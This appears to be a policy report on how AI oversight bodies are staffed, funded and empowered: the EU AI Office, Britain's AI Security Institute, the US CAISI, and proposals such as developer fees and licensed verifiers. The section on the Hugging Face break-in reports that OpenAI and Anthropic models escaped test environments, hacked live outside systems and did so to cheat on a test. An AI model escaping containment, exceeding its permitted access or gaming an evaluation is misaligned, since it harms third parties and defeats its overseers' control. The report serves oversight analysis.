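The safety team and a separate compliance team do most of the enforcement work on general-purpose models. The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety team at 36, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 40. Most of the safety team had technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

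According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from September 2025, the Office had €46.5 million in funding, less than half of what Britain's AI Security Institute started with. Its job advertisements offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. Gardhouse and colleagues report that METR pays research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000, and that senior technical staff in the European offices of leading AI companies can earn $422,000 or more, not counting shares.

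The Office's hiring rules make recruitment harder still. It can employ only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the job was still vacant in September 2025. The Office has since filled it.

Despite these problems, the safety team attracted good early recruits from Oxford University, Google and the British institute. But at least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. A larger budget would not solve these problems on its own, just as fee income did not fill the FDA's vacancies. The Office would also need permission to pay more and hire faster.

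The Office can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside. Its Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts can warn it of a systemic risk or carry out evaluations. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of contract work on testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU's cybersecurity agency helps too. This is a sensible way to obtain rare skills, but Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. They may also work for the developers, so the Office has to check for conflicts of interest.

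Computing power is another weakness. Running a large model through long tests is expensive, and the Act doesn't specify where the Office will get the computers. Renting them from a commercial cloud provider could expose confidential models or data. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with the British institute's priority access to national supercomputers.

### The call for 160 people

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to raise its enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models.

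The team would have to grow by about 45% a year to go from 36 people to 160 in four years. But the 36 excludes the compliance team. If the 160 would include both teams, which together had 72 people in July 2026, the required growth is only 22% a year.

The Office has recently grown at close to that lower rate. In September 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. Ten months later it had 145, an annual growth rate of slightly under 20%. At that pace the two enforcement teams would have about 150 people by mid-2030, but the safety team alone would have fewer than 80.

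Even 45% annual staff growth would not be enough if the workload doubled every year. After four years the workload would be 16 times as large and the staff 4.4 times as large, so each employee would have about 3.6 times as much work. The letter's target therefore makes sense only if the workload grows much more slowly or if software does much of the checking.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was already adding them, but Soares notes that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the two enforcement teams, the teams would have 110 people and would need to grow by only 13% a year to reach 160 by 2030.

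But some of those posts will have to cover new duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU governments approved in June 2026, makes the Office responsible for AI within very large online platforms and for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and a scheme for supervised testing. So the Office could grow considerably without adding many people who can evaluate a frontier model.

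### National authorities

National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules, including those for high-risk AI in areas such as employment and education. Many were not ready in 2026, and Gardhouse and colleagues found that member states were still deciding how to structure them and how large to make them. A German draft law proposed 100 posts for its national authority, nearly three times the size of the EU's safety team. Member states and the Commission are also competing for the same small group of experts.

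Each country must also provide a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI products under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) warns that countries may struggle to build the capacity for this and may interpret the Act differently. Sandboxes directly help only the firms that take part, and they take a lot of staff time that could otherwise go to enforcement.

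The Digital Omnibus has given national authorities more time by delaying the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. For general-purpose models, the more important decision was to centralize enforcement in Brussels. Europe's privacy law depends on national regulators, and critics consider some of them underfunded and inconsistent. With a single enforcer, an AI developer cannot seek out a lenient country's regulator the way the US mortgage lender Countrywide could switch to the Office of Thrift Supervision.

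### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test. On 31 July Anthropic said its own models had broken into three outside organisations during testing.

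The public learned of both cases from the companies' disclosures, not from an EU inspection. When OpenAI disclosed its case, the Office did not yet have the power to demand documents, so it had to rely on the company's cooperation. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both developers later gave the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient.

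OpenAI and Anthropic were more open about the break-ins than Boeing was about MCAS. But a regulator that depends on disclosure can learn only what the developer has noticed, and the developer's monitors may miss something an AI agent does.

### Whether the Act covers testing

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that this puts both sets of break-ins outside the Office's jurisdiction. Officials could reply that the break-ins show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

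The exclusion does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Hugging Face's systems were live, but neither company intended its models to attack anyone, so this exception probably doesn't help the Commission much.

The Commission may have a better argument if one of the models was already on sale, because the exclusion covers only testing before release. However, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still apply to models that a company never releases. The Act's preamble partly supports this, because it exempts a model used purely for internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's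 rights are not affected. A model that helps build the company's next product might fail the first condition.

The wording of the exclusion still seems to favour the companies on the tests themselves. If a court agreed, the Office could regulate a model after release but would have little power over its most dangerous period of testing. This gap would grow because developers increasingly use unreleased models to write code and do research. An amendment to the Act could close it, but hiring more staff would not.

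### From information requests to investigations

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

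Sending similar questions to many companies at once was a good start, because the Office can compare the answers, as regulators did in the 2009 bank stress test. This approach also suits a small staff because the companies do most of the information gathering, though the Office still has to judge whether their answers are true.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The Office had sent both companies formal requests for details of the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU.

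On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or be delayed until January. On 6 December, Stanciuc quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies". Formal proceedings could lead to fines, but the Commission had not announced any by then.

If the cases open in December, about five months will have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, roughly as long as American regulators took to explain the 2010 flash crash. A fine could take much longer. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later, a period in which a frontier developer could release several generations of models.

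An investigation can still change behaviour before it ends. Christoph argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission opened cases and published preliminary findings. The Office could get the same effect more quickly if OpenAI and Anthropic offered binding commitments on how they isolate models during tests. Such commitments would also avoid years of argument over the research exclusion.

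### Whether a small unit is enough

Well before the Office gained its powers, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, warned about its size and called for more than 200 people to implement the AI rules. The Office then had about 85 staff, of whom only around 30 worked on the Act. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code later proposed 100 people for the safety team and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics, including an ally of the Commission's president, were still faulting the pace and resources of enforcement in October 2026.

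The Commission points to its technical staff and new legal powers. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's position that the law is strong enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. This answers part of the criticism, since the Office doesn't need to do the developers' safety work. But the threat of penalties is credible only if the Office can tell when that work is poor.

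Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the rules firmly enforced, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. If the safety team's 38 people covered only five developers, there would be seven or eight people for each, about as many as the 2009 stress test had per bank.

A team of this size might be able to examine major releases at the current pace. If five developers each released a major model every three months, there would be 20 models to examine a year. If each examination took four people 11 weeks, about as long as METR spent at Anthropic, the work would occupy 20 people for a year of 44 working weeks, leaving 18 for incidents, investigations and everything else. If releases became twice as frequent, or each examination took twice as much work, the examinations would need 40 people, more than the whole team.

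These assumptions are generous to the Office, because METR's task at Anthropic was much narrower. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that METR alone had 30 employees and focused almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. The Office also has to consider biological weapons, manipulation and the other systemic risks.

A small unit can therefore probably investigate a few serious incidents and question the main developers, but it would struggle to test every important model itself. It could manage better by spot-checking the developers' own tests instead of repeating them all, without warning developers which tests it will check. However, supervisors of Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank found major faults but didn't act in time. The Office's leaders could reduce the risk of a similar delay by deciding now which findings would lead them to restrict a model.

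They will also need political support to do it. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. An order restricting a leading American AI model would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

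## The American and British government testing centres

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test advanced models that developers agree to share, but neither can demand a model from a developer or keep one off the market. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, while the EU AI Office, which has strong legal powers, has about 40 people in its safety team. The American body has much less money than the British one, and American politics disrupted the work of both in 2026.

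The Biden administration founded the American centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, President Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This section uses the name CAISI because most of the sources do.

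### How Britain hired its testers

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government created in 2023 with £100 million. It describes itself as a startup inside government, and it recruited its leaders accordingly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Well-known researchers make it easier to hire others, because researchers want colleagues they can learn from.

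Pay was probably not the main attraction. In 2025 the institute advertised research jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, with a special allowance for technical skills making up around half of the highest salaries. The top salary is roughly $190,000, which is less than METR pays its most junior research engineers. It is also slightly below the $195,200 maximum on the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, so the American government could match British pay without any special authority.

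Britain's larger advantage is the money and access that support its staff's work. The institute has £66 million a year with long-term funding commitments, priority access to public supercomputers, and more than £15 million for outside researchers. Leading developers have also let its staff test models before release, an opportunity few employers outside the AI companies can offer.

The institute's researchers test how much a model can help with a cyberattack and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. They also study whether a model can do AI research on its own, copy itself or manipulate people, and how to control a model that does not behave as its makers intended. The institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that other testers can use it.

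### Why cheap tests can mislead

In July 2026 the UK institute warned that a low-budget test can understate a model's abilities. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises its advice that anyone reading an estimate of a model's cyber risk should consider how much computing power the testers used. Otherwise, developers and policymakers could misjudge whether a model is safe to release. The institute added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

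An AI agent attacks a computer system in many steps, and it often does better with more time to reason or more attempts. Suppose a model has an independent 2% chance of completing a particular attack on each try. Testers would have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed within ten tries and a 98% chance within 200. At $100 per try, the short test would cost $1,000 and the long one $20,000. A criminal gang that expected to steal millions would pay the higher price, so the short test would give a false sense of safety.

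The cost difference grows with the number of tasks and models. A set of 100 such tasks would cost $100,000 per model at ten tries each, and $2 million at 200 tries each. Testing 20 major releases a year would cost $2 million with the short tests or $40 million with the long ones. Testers could save money by starting with short tests and running longer ones only where the model came close to succeeding, but they would need experienced staff to recognise a near miss.

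Britain's supercomputers are of limited help here, because the leading closed models run on their developers' machines. A developer can let the institute use those machines for free, but the institute then depends on the developer for computing power as well as the model.

### What a full American centre would cost

CAISI had about $15 million in financial year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Congress supplied $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a loan from a government technology fund that CAISI could spend over 2025 and 2026. Congress did not guarantee its share. The instructions that accompanied the budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

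The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, says the extra $16 million would pay for more evaluations of American and foreign models. The request also includes 34 new AI posts. A NIST presentation puts CAISI's total at $28 million, apparently because it counts almost $1 million of general adjustments to NIST's AI budget.

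IFP estimates that a minimal centre would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. It estimated how many people CAISI would need for each task assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, after talking to evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at similar bodies such as the British institute. It assumed that each employee would cost about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration. It took that ratio from NIST's accounts.

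| Fully equipped centre | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff | About $13 million |
| Other overheads (10% of staff costs) | About $6 million |
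| Outside contracts and grants (10% of the total so far) | About $7 million |
| Computing power (8% of the same total) | About $6 million |
| Total | $84 million |

IFP published the first four figures, the percentages and the total, and the other amounts follow from them. The $13 million for leadership and support looks high. IFP assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, which would cost $5 million to $9 million.

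On these assumptions, $84 million would pay for about 180 people and $26 million for fewer than 60. The smaller centre could test new models for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and check Chinese models for hidden backdoors. It would have little time left for intelligence agencies or industry. If all 34 new posts in the White House request were at CAISI, the extra $16 million would be about $470,000 per post, close to IFP's estimate of about $460,000 per person including computing and contracts.

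The estimate depends most on the number of staff, because every other cost is a multiple of it, and that number is a judgement. IFP acknowledges, for example, that many more people could usefully do research on detecting backdoors. The multiplier for overheads also matters a great deal. If it were 1.4 instead of 1.8, the full centre would cost $65 million. If CAISI instead had to pay salaries of $270,000, the middle of METR's range, and its overheads per person stayed the same, the total would rise to about $102 million.

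The cost of computing power is the least convincing part of the estimate. The British warning suggests that thorough tests could cost far more than $6 million a year; they cost $40 million in the example above. If computing costs were four times what IFP assumed, the full centre would need about $101 million.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it devoted the same share of its national budget to it as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the national budget.

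### What Congress has appropriated

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed CAISI's full-year budget for the financial year that began in October. The government was running on a stopgap law that lasted until 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's funding rate, which for CAISI is about $10 million. Because the loan covered only 2025 and 2026, CAISI's funding has probably fallen by about a third while models have become more capable and more expensive to test.

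The House's longer-term bill would give the laboratories of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $725 million, 14% less than in 2026, according to NIST's presentation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* accompanies a rival bill, which was also still a proposal. IFP points out that NIST's managers could move money to CAISI themselves. But raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take an amount equal to more than 9% of the House's proposed laboratory budget.

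A separate bill, by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. At the hearing in July, Obernolte said CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He had proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right figure, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

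The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the larger sum. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI needed more resources and said it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI therefore had support from both parties and the White House, but that support had produced no extra money by December.

### The June order

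In the spring of 2026, CAISI was testing models fairly openly. On 1 May it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that four days later the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release and study their security risks. Microsoft also agreed to develop shared testing datasets and signed a similar agreement with the British institute, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

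By then, Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how unprepared the government was for AI that could carry out large cyberattacks by itself. IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the leading role in cyber testing. He told the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks developers to share these models with it for up to 30 days before they give them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Scientific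 American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* notes that this sharing is voluntary.

A model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the order reasonably aims to give defenders time to repair their systems first. The NSA also has expertise and secret knowledge of attacks that a civilian centre lacks. But 30 days is less than half the 11 weeks that METR spent at Anthropic, and a developer can refuse to share a model. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, who objected that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review".

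The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge which models meet it, because no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. It also criticises the government for not publishing any criteria for choosing trusted partners. It suggests that research centres already doing classified work for the government could check the assessments. These centres do not depend on developers for money, though an extra check would take time.

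### The halt to publication

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI because of national-security concerns. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that they had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. There is a good argument for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of what a model can attack could help criminals choose which models to use.

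Budd accepted the need for security but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American companies about security flaws in Chinese models and that other researchers build on its findings. Officials could have met both concerns by withholding the details of dangerous attacks and publishing the rest.

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what developers had agreed to or whether they were keeping to it.

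The secrecy might make developers more willing to share information, as the nuclear industry's own inspectors found when they stopped circulating their reports. But those inspectors worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. CAISI had no such regulator behind it, and publishing its findings was one of its few ways to put pressure on a company.

### Who CAISI reports to

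CAISI also lost its leaders. In April the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, then pushed him out after four days, according to Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has since run the centre as well.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), which carried the story, reports that critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think working more closely with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

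No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a finding. But if CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders would have no way of noticing a change. Congress also cannot easily find out who gave an unwritten instruction.

The White House has other ways to influence developers without a law. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the autumn, Trump asked developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact and created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate AI policy. On 9 October, the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. A company that wants government contracts or favourable rules may find it hard to refuse such requests, but the White House can drop them at any time.

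### Britain has to wait

In September the British institute learned how much its access to new models depended on the American government. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them.

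*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior American official who gave the simple reason that "they're American companies" and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) gives the better reason that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The concern is understandable, but the institute is part of an allied government and had been testing unreleased models for years. If American agencies took the full 30 days and the developer then released the model at once, the institute would have no time to test it before release.

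According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian news report, the companies did not object, and Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. If the request had any legal force, no one made that public. Britain had no law entitling the institute to see the models.

The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The dispute had been public for only 17 days, but two leading developers had released major models just before it began. When models come out at that pace, even a short interruption can prevent the institute from testing a new one before the public gets it.

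### What testers can do without legal powers

Skilled testers can achieve a lot when a developer cooperates. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws with another technique to take over the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix such faults, and it got expert help for free.

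Cooperation is less certain when a finding would delay a profitable release. The testers can advise the developer or warn ministers, but they cannot order a change. A developer can also stop sharing its models, as the investment banks could leave the SEC's voluntary programme. Testers who know this may avoid publishing criticism that would anger a company, even if nobody asks them to.

Once a model is public, the institute can test it without special permission, and its expertise still helps governments understand the danger. But by then attackers can use the model too. Testers may also lack the versions without safeguards that developers sometimes provide before release. Those versions show more clearly what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

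Models whose weights anyone can download are the main exception to the need for a developer's permission, because a government can run them on its own computers for as long as it likes. CAISI, for example, did not need DeepSeek's permission to examine its models. For the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a larger budget would pay for longer tests but would not give a government the right to begin them.

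## Proposals for expanding AI oversight

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed five main ways to strengthen AI oversight: charging developers for the oversight, licensing private verifiers, stationing government inspectors inside the companies, giving regulators AI tools, and slowing development. The most detailed American plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

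| Proposal | Closest past case | In law by December 2026 | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees on developers | Drug-review fees | Illinois and New York, starting January 2027 | FRONTIER Act's registration fee |
| Private verifiers | Boeing's designees | Yearly audits in Illinois, starting January 2028 | Licensed verifiers |
| Inspectors inside developers | Resident nuclear inspectors | Nowhere | No leading bill includes them |
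| AI tools for regulators | The SEC's MIDAS | Agencies can already buy them | Routine use on developers' records |
| Slowing development | The FAA's limit on 737 MAX output | EU power to restrict a model on sale | US emergency orders, a pause, a ban |

### Fees on developers

The EU already charges large online platforms for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission divides the yearly cost among the largest platforms and search engines based on their monthly users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

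Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and the EU's General Court annulled them on 10 September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in its decisions to each company, but the law required it to use a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule. The companies did not get their money back. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and kept the fees in force temporarily so the Commission could adopt the method properly. Lawmakers who want a similar fee for AI would be wise to write the formula into the law itself, because companies have good reason to contest any detail the regulator fills in later.

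Spending on AI development would be a better basis for an AI fee than the number of users, since an unreleased model has no users but may still need close supervision. Capping the fee based on net income would cause problems because young AI companies often lose money. Meta and TikTok complained that the EU's cap exempts loss-making platforms with many users, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). If five developers equally shared the $84 million that the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated for a full American testing centre, each would pay $16.8 million. If the cap exempted three of them, the other two would pay $42 million each.

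Large developers could easily afford the equal share. The FRONTIER Act classes a developer as "very large" if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion of revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. For a company that barely qualified, $16.8 million would be about 1% of average annual revenue.

New York and Illinois have both passed fees that cover the whole cost of running their new AI safety laws. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* divides the cost among large developers in "pro rata shares". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* does the same and lets the state recover any shortfall from earlier years. The FRONTIER Act's fee covers only the cost of registering developers. The bill would also override state laws on catastrophic AI risk, so as written it could replace the two state fees with this narrower one.

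Fees could also make the regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Von Knebel cites the FDA's reliance on drug-company fees as an example of regulatory capture. The evidence on the FDA is mixed, but an AI regulator funded by only five companies would be more vulnerable to capture. A law can reduce this risk by fixing the total fees in advance, making payment compulsory, and keeping developers out of negotiations over how the regulator spends the money. Too little funding also undermines independence because, as Von Knebel notes, poorly funded regulators rely more on companies for information and staff.

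### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private firms to oversee AI developers. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, and every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed firm of its choice. These firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any firm that fell short. It would then supervise a few firms instead of every model, and the firms could pay market salaries.

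The FRONTIER Act would apply much of this plan to very large developers. A new Commerce Department official would license the verifiers, who would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and explain how they would keep their tests up to date. The verifiers could read unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, including models that a developer uses only internally. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the government, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

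A verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had approved proved poorly protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that this system can keep pace with the science because the law does not fix a single testing method. This partly answers Dickinson's warning that agencies' rules go out of date because the procedures for changing them are slow. OpenAI also supports compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

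The bill requires verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very difficult. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, since the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, which raises the expected loss to $100 billion. No existing test can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities, so a strict verifier and a lenient one could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

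Illinois has passed a simpler version. From January 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. But the auditor does not need a licence, and checks companies against their own safety standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with weak standards could still pass.

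The dispute over licensing intensified in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own competence, and the department could never set standards for them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes a prediction by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hadfield and Clark's plan uses licences to prevent that kind of competition, but the bill from Anthropic, Clark's company, omits them.

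Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Days later the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim is mostly critical of the draft but thinks it handles company security and escaped models better than the FRONTIER Act does.

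Unlicensed evaluators could at least start sooner. The FRONTIER Act gives the government 180 days to write licensing rules. Developers then have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government licenses the first suitable one. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers might not have to hire one until the second half of 2028. At the recent pace, about three landmark models would come out before then. Congress could shorten the wait by letting registered evaluators begin at once and requiring licences later.

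A licensed verifier can still be lenient. Von Knebel points out that the SEC's official recognition of credit rating agencies protected the biggest ones from competition and contributed to the 2008 crisis. Companies chose and paid the agencies that rated the securities they sold. The FRONTIER Act would likewise let each developer choose its verifier.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to make AI audits more reliable. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe assigning auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paying them from a central fund and having some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. AI audits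 are harder to recheck than pollution readings, but random assignment and central payment would work in the same way. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse that would fund AI audits and assign the auditors.

Verifiers also need a way to get their findings acted on. Because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November 2026 review, readers had to take much of the review's conclusion on trust. The FRONTIER Act would at least give the government the verifier's report, whereas Illinois requires only that developers send officials the redacted copy.

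### Government inspectors inside developers

A government could station its own inspectors at each developer, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. This idea has less organised support than private verification. The FRONTIER Act would give continuous access to private verifiers, not to officials, and the EU AI Act does not provide for resident inspectors.

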